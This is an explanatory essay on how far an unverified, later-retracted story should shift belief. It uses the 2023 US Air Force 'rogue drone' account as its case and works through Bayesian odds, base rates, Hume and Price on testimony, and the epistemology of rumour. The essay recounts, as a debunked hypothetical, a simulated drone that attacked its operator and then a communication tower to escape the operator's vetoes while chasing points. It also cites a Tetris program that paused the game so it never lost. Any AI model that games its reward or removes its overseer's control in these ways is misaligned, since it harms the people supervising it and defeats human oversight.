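# Unverified rumours in AI safety discussion: when a plausible but false story should still shift concern

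## The rogue drone story of 2023 and the question it raises

Stories about AI systems that deceive, disobey or harm people often circulate before anyone has checked them. Some turn out to be false but describe something that many readers still think could happen, and those readers then disagree about whether the false story gave them any reason for concern. One such disagreement arose after an American colonel said at a London conference in May 2023 that a simulated drone had attacked its own operator. The account went viral on 1 June, and the colonel withdrew it the next day.

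### From the talk to the correction

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit, held on 23 and 24 May 2023. He also led the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a hub for drone and autonomy testing, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. The audience therefore had good reason to think he knew what the Air Force had tested.

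The story first spread from the Society's own recap of the event, which news outlets later quoted. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, gave Hamilton a few paragraphs near the end of a long article, under a heading about whether Skynet, the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films, was already here. In their account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and the operator's refusals prevented it from earning them, so it attacked the operator. The trainers then deducted points for attacking the operator, and the drone instead attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

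Nothing in the passage marked these events as imaginary. Robinson and Bridgewater called them "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation" and, of the second stage, "We trained the system". When an officer in charge of testing says "we" and uses the past tense, people will assume that his service did what he describes. A speaker describing a hypothetical would normally say "suppose" or "imagine", and the recap has neither word. But the recap is condensed, and Hamilton may have given some signal on stage that the two writers left out.

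On the evening of Thursday 1 June, the story reached a mass audience through Vice's article *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. The British broadcaster Channel 4 reported that the article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. All of these reports relied on one man's remarks. According to its update notes, Vice put quotation marks around "Kills" at 8:37 that evening and added details to make clear that no real person had died.

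The Air Force denied the story the same evening, according to press text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) dates the statement to 2 June. The difference is probably only a few hours, since Vice added the denial at 12:55 a.m. Spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the department "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that the colonel's comments had been taken out of context. For a short time, the public had two contradictory official accounts. The War Zone pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know of an obscure test at Eglin. Its reporter had asked Hamilton's test wing about the matter and received no answer. Defense News reporters also contacted the wing on Thursday and learned only that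 Hamilton was unavailable.

On the morning of Friday 2 June, the Royal Aeronautical Society added a correction to its recap, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", but added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Vice rewrote its article at 7:30 that morning. *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (Dillard, 2023), published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, records that the new headline had the official saying he "misspoke". Robinson also publicised the correction on Twitter.

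A little uncertainty remains because nobody outside the Air Force can inspect every simulation it has run. Channel 4 and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) both acknowledged this limit. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also had no details of the thought experiment or of where outside the military it began. But the only known source had withdrawn the claim, his employer had denied it, and no other witness had come forward. On 5 June Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, sensibly rated the claim False for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact.

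People who had read and accepted the same correction still disagreed about whether a plausible story, once refuted, leaves any reason to be more worried than before. Some thought the story still showed something, because systems trained to earn points were already known for finding unwelcome ways to earn them. Evan Murphy made this case in an exchange that Mowshowitz (2023) reproduced in *AI #15*, part of a weekly newsletter on AI. Others thought that a story about something that never happened shows nothing. Cory Doctorow's essay *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, published on Pluralistic, opens with "It didn't happen" and repeats the sentence twice more within a few paragraphs.

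### The report, the event and the general claim

People who argue about "the drone story" are often arguing about different claims, and it helps to give each its own letter.

The report, R, is the fact that someone told the story, whether or not the story is true. Here, R is the fact that Hamilton told a London audience about a simulated drone that killed its operator. R is still true after the correction, because Hamilton confirmed that he had told the story when he said he misspoke.

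The event claim, E, is that the incident took place as told: the Air Force trained a drone in simulation, and the drone, in pursuit of points, attacked first its operator and then the tower. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reported a suggestion from social media that any such experiment was more likely a planned scenario, with no machine learning behind the drone's choices. If the Air Force had run an exercise of that sort, E would still be false even if the simulated drone had killed its operator, because in Hamilton's telling the system arrived at the tactic by itself.

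H is the general claim that people take the incident to support. A fair wording here is that AI systems trained on rewards often work around their overseers. This training, called reinforcement learning, lets a program try actions, scores the results, and adjusts the program towards whatever scored well. Nobody has to tell the program how to score well, so it sometimes does so in ways its designers did not want.

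What counts as support for H depends on its exact wording. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a program that learned to play Tetris and would pause the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Scharre said such surprises are common, but mostly come from systems that take directions literally or exploit a flaw in the scoring. They rarely involve a system that understands its situation and turns on its controller. Someone could accept many cases like the Tetris one and still doubt H, because the Tetris program had no overseer to work around.

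A listener who hears R and ends up believing H has taken two steps. The step from R to E rests on trust in a speaker, which philosophers discuss under the name of testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that much of ordinary knowledge, such as world geography, depends on testimony, and raises the puzzle that people often seem to have no ground for these beliefs beyond the speaker's word. The step from E to H generalises from one case. Even a real simulation would have been a single observation, made under conditions that somebody chose, and a drone with a badly designed points system could attack its operator even if most trained systems never do anything similar.

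So E and H can each be true without the other. After 2 June, R was true, E was almost certainly false, and H was as open to argument as any general claim about a young technology.

In principle, the correction needs the same scrutiny as the original story. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI #15* asked whether people who dismissed every alternative to "he misspoke" were being as uncritical as those who had believed the original story. The question is fair. The denial from headquarters supports Hamilton's second account, but both statements come from the same institution, which had an interest in ending the affair. The correction is still more plausible, because a cover-up would have required a real test, a staff who all kept silent about it, and a colonel who first described it to a room that included the press.

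### Rumours, lies, mistakes, hypotheticals and fiction

A rumour is a claim that people pass on without confirmation, whether or not it later proves true. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (2007) uses a narrower definition, in which the claim must also be useful to the people who share it and arise amid "ambiguity, danger or potential threat". The drone story fits both definitions. It broke within days of an open letter in which technology executives and engineers warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

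People who spread a rumour in conversation often begin with "I heard that…", which *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines* (2026) treats as a kind of disclaimer about the rumour's truth. Online, people tend to drop the disclaimer. One widely shared tweet, which Full Fact quotes, began by stating flatly that the Air Force had trained an AI drone to destroy missile sites. Its author attached a screenshot of the recap but did not indicate in the text that the whole account depended on one speaker.

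Whether a claim is a rumour depends on what the people passing it on have confirmed, while the words "lie", "mistake", "hypothetical" and "fiction" describe what the original speaker was doing. A liar asserts something he believes is false and wants others to believe it. A mistaken speaker is sincere but wrong. Someone who offers a hypothetical asks the audience to consider a case without asserting that it happened. A fiction writer invents events for readers who know they are invented. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown also presented fiction at the London summit, in "Stories from the Future", a series of vignettes meant to make decision-makers think about new technology.

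A hypothetical, a slip of the tongue or a lie can start a rumour once listeners repeat it as fact. Hamilton said his story was a hypothetical that he had described as if it had happened. Mowshowitz found it very hard to believe that Hamilton had misspoken rather than lied, though he conceded that a lie made little strategic sense. Doctorow called it a lie and suggested that the motive was to make the drone seem worth buying, since it was clever enough to outwit its operator. The public record does not show what Hamilton intended. The distinction still matters to a listener, because a sincere witness who gets the details wrong has usually observed something, while someone who invents a hypothetical may not have observed anything.

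Plausibility is how well a story fits what the hearer already believes, so it varies between hearers. Hamilton thought his scenario plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that it could not have happened as described. He thought the story had confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI. A plausible story can still be improbable. Adding the attack on the tower to the attack on the operator makes the drone's behaviour seem more coherent, but it cannot make the story more probable, because both attacks would then have to have happened.

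### Bayes' rule and base rates

The standard tool for asking how far a piece of evidence should change a belief is Bayes' rule. It uses two probabilities for the same claim: the prior, which a person gives the claim before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior, which the person gives it afterwards. The rule is simplest when both take the form of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule reads:

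posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With R as the evidence and E as the claim, and with P(E | R) standing for the probability of E given R, the same rule is:

P(E | R) / P(not-E | R) = P(E) / P(not-E) × P(R | E) / P(R | not-E)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(E | R) equals P(R | E) × P(E) / P(R), and P(not-E | R) equals P(R | not-E) × P(not-E) / P(R). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(R) and gives the rule. If the ratio P(R | E) / P(R | not-E) is above 1, the evidence raises the probability of the claim. A ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

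Suppose a neighbour sends a message one evening saying that tomorrow's 7:40 train will not run. The numbers in this example are invented. The railway cancels this train on one morning in ten, so the prior odds of a cancellation are 1 to 9. The neighbour hears of the cancellation and writes on 60% of the evenings before one, but also misreads the timetable and writes on 2% of the evenings before the train runs. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30, so the posterior odds are 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%.

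Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 evenings, 100 come before a cancellation and produce 60 messages. The other 900 produce 18 false alarms, so 60 of the 78 messages are correct.

Now suppose that the neighbour likes drama and sends a false alarm on 20% of the evenings before a normal morning. The likelihood ratio drops to 3 and the posterior to 25%, even though the neighbour is just as good at noticing real cancellations. Suppose instead that the neighbour is careful again, but the railway cancels only one train in a hundred. The ratio is back to 30, but the prior odds are now 1 to 99, so the same message that made a cancellation likely on the first railway gives a posterior of only about 23% on this one.

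The railway's cancellation rate is an example of a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind occur, or reports of a given kind prove true, in the relevant class of cases. These two rates can differ widely. In the first version of the example, the base rate of cancellations is 10%, but 77% of the neighbour's messages are true. Someone with a long record of past messages could use the second figure directly and skip the calculation.

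Both figures are hard to find for the drone story, and the first difficulty is choosing a class. Hamilton's remarks belong among officers' statements about the work of their own service, most of which are presumably accurate. They also belong among alarming stories about AI that spread online in an evening, and among accounts of trained systems that found an unwelcome way to score. Two careful people who start from different classes can give E very different priors before considering any details of what Hamilton said.

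## How far an unconfirmed report should move belief

On the evening of 1 June 2023, readers of the drone story had little more than the report itself (R), with no record of the simulation and no second witness. The report's strength as evidence that the event had happened (E) depended on its likelihood ratio, P(R | E) / P(R | not-E).

Most people concentrate on the top half of the ratio and ask whether the speaker was in a position to know, as Hamilton was. The bottom half, the chance of a false telling, is harder to judge because it covers every way the story can arise without the event, including a lie, a joke, a hypothetical told in the past tense, or a write-up that leaves out the word "suppose". None of these has to be likely to weaken the evidence considerably. If E has a prior of 1% and the chance of a false telling is also 1%, the report can raise E to about even odds at most, even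 if a real event would certainly have been reported.

### Plausibility on both sides of the ratio

People usually take a plausible story more seriously because it starts with a higher prior. That reason is sound but incomplete, because a plausible story is also easier to invent, and listeners question it less before they repeat it. Plausibility therefore raises both the prior and the chance that the story would be told even if it were false.

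David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748, reprinted 1910), observed that reports of marriages start more easily and spread faster in country towns than any others. Two young people of similar standing need only meet a couple of times before the whole neighbourhood pairs them off. The neighbours invent the match because it is plausible. Hume put such reports down to the pleasure of being first with interesting news, and thought sensible people ignored them until they had better evidence.

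A less plausible story can be more credible once someone has told it, if it is enough less likely to be told falsely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one story describes a drone attacking its operator to score more points. Its prior is 1 in 100, and someone would tell it 50% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false. In a second story, a drone in training keeps circling one particular car park and the engineers never learn why. Its prior is only 1 in 400, and it has the same 50% chance of being told if true. But it resembles no film and nobody gains by making it up, so the chance of it being told if false is only 0.5%. After each story is told, the probability that it is true is about 14% for the first and 20% for the second.

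When a story "sounds right" to a reader, that feeling is some evidence that the event could happen and some evidence that people would say it had happened even if it hadn't, but the feeling alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Three explanations of one report

Not-E covers very different situations. The Air Force might have run a simulation in which somebody scripted the attack or the label "AI" was misleading, or it might have run no simulation at all. The table compares these explanations using invented numbers.

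| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the report | Posterior | Posterior if false stories are catchier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation happened as told | 1% | 50% | 19% | 11% |
| A rigged or mislabelled simulation happened | 4% | 30% | 45% | 26% |
| No simulation happened | 95% | 1% (3% in the last column) | 36% | 63% |

The calculation is easier to follow as counts out of 10,000 cases. In 100 of them, the simulation happened as told, and half of these produce the report, giving 50 reports. In another 400, the simulation was rigged or mislabelled, and 30% of these produce the report, giving 120. In the remaining 9,500, there was no simulation, and 1% of these produce the report, giving 95. Each explanation's posterior probability is its share of the 265 total reports.

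E is true only in the first row. The report has raised the probability of E from 1% to 19%, but E is still the least likely of the three possibilities. The probability that some simulation took place has risen from 5% to 64%.

Now suppose false stories of this kind are catchier, and people tell them in 3% of the cases with no simulation instead of 1%. Those cases now produce 285 reports instead of 95. The chance that any simulation took place falls from 64% to 37%, so the best guess is now that none did. Nobody can estimate the rate of catchy false stories closely enough to say whether it is 1% or 3%. Two sensible readers could therefore have disagreed that evening about whether there was a simulation without either making a mistake in reasoning.

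### The sceptics who found the catch

Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the affair in his newsletter a week later. By his account, almost everyone he followed saw that the original version was too neat, and many concluded that the simulation was real but that someone had rigged it or described it wrongly. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who had quoted Edouard Harris to this effect. Another commentator, Adam Ozimek, took the story as good news because it suggested that the Air Force was planning ahead for bad scenarios. People reasoned this way because the alternative was an outright lie, and nobody was alleging one.

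The main lesson Mowshowitz drew for himself was that a reader who thinks he knows what is wrong with a story should still consider that all of it may be made up. The flaws may be distortions of a true account, or they may be signs of fabrication.

The three-hypothesis example supports him. Suppose a reader works out that the simulation cannot have happened as told. That rules out the 50 reports in the first row and leaves 120 from rigged or mislabelled simulations and 95 from no simulation. The chance that the story is made up rises from 36% to 44%, or from 63% to 70% with the catchier false stories. The sceptic wrongly moves the whole 19% from the first row to the second, as if the catch had fully explained the report. Bayes' rule divides it between the two remaining rows in proportion to their size.

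A flaw can have a larger effect than this if invention explains it better. Mowshowitz thought it was strange to include a communication tower in a simulation and said it should have made everyone more doubtful, although he could think of good reasons for one. Someone who is only telling a story can add a tower without any extra work. If an account of a rigged simulation were half as likely as an invented account to include a tower (again an invented figure), 60 accounts of rigged simulations and 95 invented accounts would remain, so the probability that the story was made up would be 61%.

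Mowshowitz thought readers should have been very sceptical of the story as first told. He gave no exact figure for whether there had been any simulation at all. He said that his own estimate of the chance of pure invention had been too low, but that confidence in pure invention would also have been wrong, because officers do not normally "misspeak" in this way. The example's range of 36% to 63% fits this view, though partly because of the assumptions built into it. A reader who thinks a colonel would describe a non-existent test only once in a thousand such cases gets a figure of about 5% for no simulation, and the arithmetic cannot show that this assumption is wrong.

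Mowshowitz also criticised several people who had rightly called the story fake, because they had based that judgement on a detail he found entirely plausible. He thought it would be unsurprising for a drone to attack an operator who could veto its strikes if the scoring rewarded the attack, the simulation allowed it, and the system had some way of discovering the option. He argued that people who reach a true conclusion for a bad reason still need to fix how they reason, and he graded the general performance as "needs improvement".

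### Hume, Price and the lottery ticket

How much should the improbability of a story count against the person who tells it? Hume's answer was a maxim about miracles. No testimony establishes a miracle unless the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event. He also held that the more unusual the reported fact, the weaker the evidence that testimony provides for it. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the maxim resembles the condition under which a report makes E more likely than not:

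P(E) × P(R | E) > P(not-E) × P(R | not-E)

The left side is the chance of a true report and the right side the chance of a false one.

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, thought Hume was wrong. He had edited the essay by Thomas Bayes that gave Bayes' rule its name. In *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, Stigler (2018) credits Price with roughly half of the published text and argues that he took up the work to refute Hume on miracles. Price replied to Hume openly in 1767, pointing out that most ordinary news is very improbable before anyone reports it. A large lottery has almost no chance of coming out in one particular order, yet everyone believes the printed result. Price argued that if a newspaper is right two times in three about uncommon facts, the odds that its next report of one is true are two to one, however improbable the fact was beforehand.

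In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman uses two cases from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to show when Price is right. In one, a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that ticket 79 has won. If 79 did win, the probability that she would say so is 0.9. If another ticket won, the probability that she would name a wrong ticket is 0.1, but she could name any of 999 wrong tickets, so she would rarely name 79. The improbability of 79 winning and the improbability of this exact mistake cancel out, so the probability that 79 won is 0.9, as it would be with a million tickets.

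In the second case, an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones. The same witness, again wrong one time in ten, reports that a white ball was drawn. Whenever she misreads a black ball, she reports a white one, because that is the only possible error. She correctly reports a white ball with probability 0.001 × 0.9 and mistakenly reports one with probability 0.999 × 0.1. Given her report, the probability that the ball was white is only 1 in 112, so Hume's principle holds here, unlike in the lottery.

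How far a report should move belief depends on whether false reports are spread over many stories or concentrated on one. Suppose the lottery witness has a side bet on 79 and says "79" every time she misreports. Her errors are no longer spread over 999 numbers, so the probability that 79 won drops from 0.9 to 1 in 112, the same as for the white ball.

Price partly recognised this himself. He remarked that people would readily believe a report that number 1500 came out first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally probable. Number 1 is striking, so somebody might have a reason to make it up. A man who knew that his listeners had bet on a number would have trouble convincing them that it had come up, while a stranger who knew nothing of the bet would convince them easily.

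Invented stories about military AI tend to be about a machine that turns against its master, rather than something mundane like a supply program that orders too many tyres. If a colonel reports the excess tyres, his report deserves about as much belief as his general record for accuracy supports. The same colonel's report of a rogue drone deserves less, even if he is just as honest that day, because a slip or a careless summary is much more likely to produce that story than the one about tyres.

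Earman is scathing about Hume's whole essay. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, disputes that verdict and calls Earman's critique an "abusive and merciless attack". Neither Hume nor Price had a general rule for the narrower question of how far a report should move belief. Earman concludes that even for miracles the answer depends on the details.

### Sources that may or may not be reliable

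In the examples so far, the hearer knows how often the witness errs. Usually a hearer has doubts about the source too, and the report itself can change them. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source reports E exactly when E is true. An unreliable source pays no attention to the facts and reports E with some fixed probability, a. This gives:

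P(R | E) = r + (1 − r)a

P(R | not-E) = (1 − r)a

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim E has a prior probability of 1% and its source has a 70% chance of being reliable. If E is a dull claim that an unreliable source would make 1% of the time, the report raises the probability of E to about 70% and leaves trust in the source unchanged. If E is a catchy claim that an unreliable source would make 5% of the time, the report raises the probability of E to only about 33%, and the probability that the source is reliable falls to 32%, because unreliable sources are prone to make such claims. In this model, a report lowers trust in its source whenever the claim's prior is below a, the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim, and raises it whenever the prior is above a.

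The model is crude, because real sources are seldom either perfect or blind to the facts, and Hamilton fits it only loosely. Few people doubted that he knew what his service had tested. The main doubt was whether he was reporting a test or illustrating a danger, so "unreliable" has to include "speaking hypothetically without saying so". With that definition, the model is still a sensible guide, because officers who want to illustrate the dangers of badly designed rewards will often choose an example like his.

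### Many outlets, one witness

According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price also complained that Hume had underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses, whose fallible evidence can together overcome a great improbability. The mathematics supports this. If the witnesses' errors are independent and each witness has the same likelihood ratio, the hearer multiplies the prior odds by that ratio once for each witness. With a prior of 1% and a ratio of 3, one witness raises the probability to about 3%, and five raise it to about 71%.

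Earman stresses that these witnesses may testify falsely more than half the time when the event has not happened. Each only needs to be more likely to report the event when it has happened than when it has not, by a margin that does not shrink toward zero as more witnesses come forward.

How much weight several reports carry together depends on whether they are independent, and people have long been careless about this. An anonymous 1699 essay in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society said that if N witnesses each provide an assurance a of the same fact, their joint assurance is 1 − (1 − a)^N. By this formula, five newspapers that are each right half the time would make a story about 97% certain. Earman shows that the formula holds only in special circumstances, and it does not hold when all five newspapers have relied on the same press release.

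Independence here has an exact meaning. The witnesses may agree with one another, and they should if the event happened. But once the hearer knows whether it happened, one witness's report must provide no further help in predicting another's. Five people who each watched the drone's screen from separate rooms might meet this condition. Vice, Insider and Fox News did not, because each of them would have run the same article about the same remarks whether or not the Air Force had ever run the simulation:

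P(article | R and E) = P(article | R and not-E)

The likelihood ratio of each further article, given R, is therefore 1. Once the hearer knows what Hamilton said, the articles add no evidence about whether the event took place. Philosophers say that R screens off the articles from E. In the five-witness example, a hearer who mistakes five copies for five witnesses assigns the event a probability of 71% instead of 3%.

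The copies do have some value, because they made it more certain that Hamilton had said these words, which a reader of a single screenshot might have doubted. A newspaper that called the base and found a second officer who had been present would have added a new witness. It therefore helps to check who each article's reporter spoke to, and whether that person knew about the event independently of Hamilton.

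Witnesses who have never met are still not independent if they have all absorbed the same images. Many Americans who say that aliens have abducted them draw similar captors and describe similar medical examinations. Earman takes the resemblance as evidence of the influence of media stories and television documentaries. Reports of rogue AI may be connected in the same way, since nearly everyone who might make one has heard of Skynet.

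A story is more likely to change when people retell it than when they copy it. If each person in a chain passes it on correctly nine times in ten, it has less than an even chance of surviving seven retellings intact. In 1699 John Craig used an estimate of this kind of decay to calculate a date for the Second Coming, assuming that Christ would return before the evidence of the Gospels ran out. Hume replied that printers and copyists reproduce a text so faithfully that it loses little even over a long chain of copies. Screenshots likewise carried the Royal Aeronautical Society's passage about Hamilton to thousands of readers without changing a word. The least reliable step was the first, from Hamilton's talk to the written account of it.

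### Selection and silence

Hamilton's talk reached readers because it was the most alarming of that year's speeches on military AI. Given this selection, the 1% in the bottom row of the three-hypothesis example has to be the chance that at least one speaker would describe a simulation that never happened. It has to cover every speaker whose remarks could have gone viral in the same way, not just Hamilton.

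Suppose, for illustration, that there are 2,000 talks on military AI in a year, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false but striking story. At least one such story will appear in about 86% of years with no real incident. If there was also a real incident, with an even chance of becoming known, the chance of hearing at least one alarming story, true or false, rises to 93%. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.1, so the fact that an alarming story went round this year is almost no evidence that an incident happened. A particular report can be much stronger evidence, but only if it has features that false stories seldom have, such as a named second witness or a document.

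Which rumours people hear also depends on which ones spread. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who worked on suppressing rumours in the Second World War, proposed that a rumour's strength depends on how important the topic is to those involved and how ambiguous the evidence is. *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines* objects that celebrity gossip travels far without being important to anyone, and suggests replacing importance with "interest". Neither version includes truth as a factor. Online, novelty may even help false stories spread further than true ones. Cardiff University's *The Epistemology of Rumours* (2024) cites research in which false stories reached up to 100,000 people, while true ones reached about 1,000 at most.

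A reader can partly correct for selection by noticing which expected reports have not appeared. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has analysed the inference "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now." It works in what he calls a coverage-reliable environment, where news of the relevant kind would normally reach the hearer. Someone must be able to find out and willing to report it, enough time must have passed, and the hearer must follow the right channels.

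The absence of a second source is also evidence, and it has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. In the example with three explanations, suppose that a simulation of either kind would have produced a second source within a day 40% of the time. After a day without one, the probability of no simulation rises from 36% to 48%. If a simulation would have produced a second source within a week 80% of the time, a week without one raises that probability to 74%, even without a denial from the Air Force. These figures are also invented, and they assume that people who worked on the simulation would talk. For a secret programme, the chance of a second source might be close to nil, and a week without one would then leave the probabilities almost unchanged.

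Silence from the party that a story accuses can be some evidence that the story is true, because someone who dislikes lying will deny a false accusation more readily than a true one. Reporters who rang Hamilton's wing on the Thursday got no answer on the substance. This gave E slight support at most. A military press office often fails to answer a sudden evening inquiry whether or not the story is true, so the likelihood ratio must have been close to 1.

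### Can rumour be a source of knowledge?

Some philosophers think the usual suspicion of rumour is a mistake. In *Rumour Has It* (2006), David Coady finds the standard arguments against believing rumours extremely weak and calls rumour an irreplaceable source of knowledge. In the chapter *Anti-Rumor Campaigns and Conspiracy-Baiting as Propaganda* (2023), he blames rumour's bad reputation on a kind of propaganda. His main argument is that a rumour's survival is evidence that it is true. A rumour, as he defines it, has passed through many people, each of whom could have stopped it. If reliable people are more likely to pass on truths than falsehoods, then a rumour that has spread has passed many small tests.

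C. A. J. Coady, another philosopher, takes the opposite view. He argues that rumour is a diseased form of testimony because it can start from mere speculation, and the people who pass it on often know nothing about the subject and may add details to improve the story. Dentith (2013), in *Have You Heard?*, mostly sides with David Coady, arguing that a person who asks "Have you heard?" is often checking. In one example, Ewan has heard that two colleagues were already a couple five months ago, and he mentions it to Amanda to find out whether it fits with what she knows. If she remembers that one of them was with somebody else at the time, the rumour stops there. Dentith uses "rumour-mongering" only for spreading a story without caring whether it is plausible, and accepts that people who do this can corrupt the process.

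The survival argument works if the people in the chain can tell truth from falsehood at all. Suppose, using invented figures, that at each of four stages hearers stop half of the false rumours but only a tenth of the true ones. A rumour that gets through all four then has a likelihood ratio of about 10. If they stop true and false rumours equally often, the ratio is 1, however many stages there are. Amanda can help Ewan because she was at the same party. None of the thousands who shared the drone story could have observed a simulation in Florida. They could only judge whether the story fitted what they already believed about AI, and a false story can pass that test as easily as a true one. Many of them had also read the same recap or article, so the story had not passed through a long series of checks.

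According to *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines*, people's readiness to spread a rumour often depends on their existing beliefs rather than its credibility. The paper treats rumour as inherently questionable because each speaker passes the claim on without taking responsibility for its truth. Reputation can partly make up for this. Cardiff University points out that Allport and Postman's experiments, in which stories became garbled as they were passed along, used people who met only once. Neighbours who will meet again have a reason to pass on good information, but someone posting anonymously online has much less to lose.

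The philosopher Axel Gelfert is more critical of rumour than David Coady but does not dismiss it altogether. He connects its value to Goldberg's idea of coverage. A claim that circulates only as rumour is suspect where official sources cover events well, because a true one would probably have reached the news. Where coverage is poor, a rumour may carry information that people could not get otherwise. A hearer therefore has to weigh trust in official channels against trust in rumour, and the right balance differs from place to place.

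According to Cardiff University, people were talking about strange deaths long before patients began to arrive for care in the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016. But rumours that medics were stealing bodies to sell the organs abroad also led families to keep sick relatives at home. The World Health Organization had set up a network to monitor rumours in 1997, and it can use a rumour that indicates where someone should look, even if the rumour is inaccurate. Dentith's example of an accurate rumour comes from a setting with far better coverage. In 2011, word that President Obama was about to announce the death of Osama bin Laden spread on Twitter almost an hour before he did so, so nobody had to rely on the rumour for long.

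Military AI looks more like Gelfert's badly covered environment. Armed forces do not publish most of their tests, so a lack of reports about a rogue drone is weak evidence that there wasn't one, and loose talk at a conference may be the first public sign of a real incident. Rumours are therefore more useful in this field, but each one is also harder to trust, because secrecy leaves few listeners who know enough to correct a false story early.

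## What is left as evidence once a story is refuted

By the morning of 2 June, readers of the drone story also had a correction. Most gave up the event claim (E), but they still disagreed about the general claim (H), that AI systems trained on rewards often work around their overseers. Some thought the false story gave H no support. Their argument is short and nearly right, but it depends on a premise that is easy to leave unstated.

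### The argument that nothing is left

The report (R) affected the probability of the hypothesis (H) only by making the event (E) more likely. Since the event did not happen, a reader should give H the same probability as someone who knows that the Air Force never ran the simulation but has never heard of Colonel Hamilton.

The premise that R mattered only through E has an exact form. Once a hearer knows whether E is true, R makes no further difference to H:

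P(H | E and R) = P(H | E)

P(H | not-E and R) = P(H | not-E)

If both equations hold, E screens off R from H, just as Hamilton's words screened off the news articles from E.

One fact can raise the probability of a second, which raises the probability of a third, without the first making the third any more likely. The philosopher William Roche points out in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* that support does pass along the chain when the middle fact screens off the two ends from each other. R raised the probability of E, and E would have raised the probability of H, so R also raised the probability of H while the story was unconfirmed. Readers who grew more worried on the Thursday evening because the simulation might have happened were reasoning correctly. By Friday, after the correction, only the equation for not-E applied, and the report no longer supported H.

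Roche's own principle needs only the weaker condition that R does not lower the probability of H once the hearer knows whether E is true. Someone who accepts only this condition can say that R was evidence for H on Thursday and was still weak evidence for it on Friday. The dispute is therefore about whether the equation for not-E holds exactly.

### Why refutation lowers the general claim only slightly

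Even if the argument is sound, H does not return exactly to where it was before the story. It ends slightly lower, for a reason that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derived in three lines. H can be true together with E or without it, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The prior of H is therefore a weighted average of the probability H would have if E were confirmed and the probability it would have if E were refuted. If confirming E would have raised the probability of H, refuting E must lower it. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists other names for the theorem, including the law of total expectation.

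Suppose, with invented numbers, that H has a prior of 30%, and that an incident like the one Hamilton described has a 2% chance of happening if H is true and a 0.5% chance if H is false. Out of 10,000 cases, H is true in 3,000, and 60 of these include the incident. H is false in the other 7,000, and 35 of these include it. If investigators confirm the incident, 95 cases remain, and H is true in 60 of them, so the probability of H rises to 63.2%. If they refute it, 9,905 cases remain, and H is true in 2,940 of them, so the probability falls to 29.7%.

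Confirmation would have added 33 percentage points, while refutation takes away about a third of a point. This can look like a trick in favour of people who want to worry, but the theorem requires it. Rearranging the equation gives the size of the fall:

fall = rise × P(E) / P(not-E)

E had a probability of just under 1% before anyone told the story, so the fall is about a hundredth of the rise. The reader had already assumed that the Air Force had run no such simulation, and the correction only confirms this.

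A refutation lowers the probability of H much more when H gave people strong reason to expect the event. Suppose a strong version of H implies a 60% chance of at least one such incident in a year of testing, compared with 10% if H is false. With the same 30% prior, a year without any incident would lower the probability of H to 16%. But refuting one story does not show that the year had no incidents, because others may have gone unreported.

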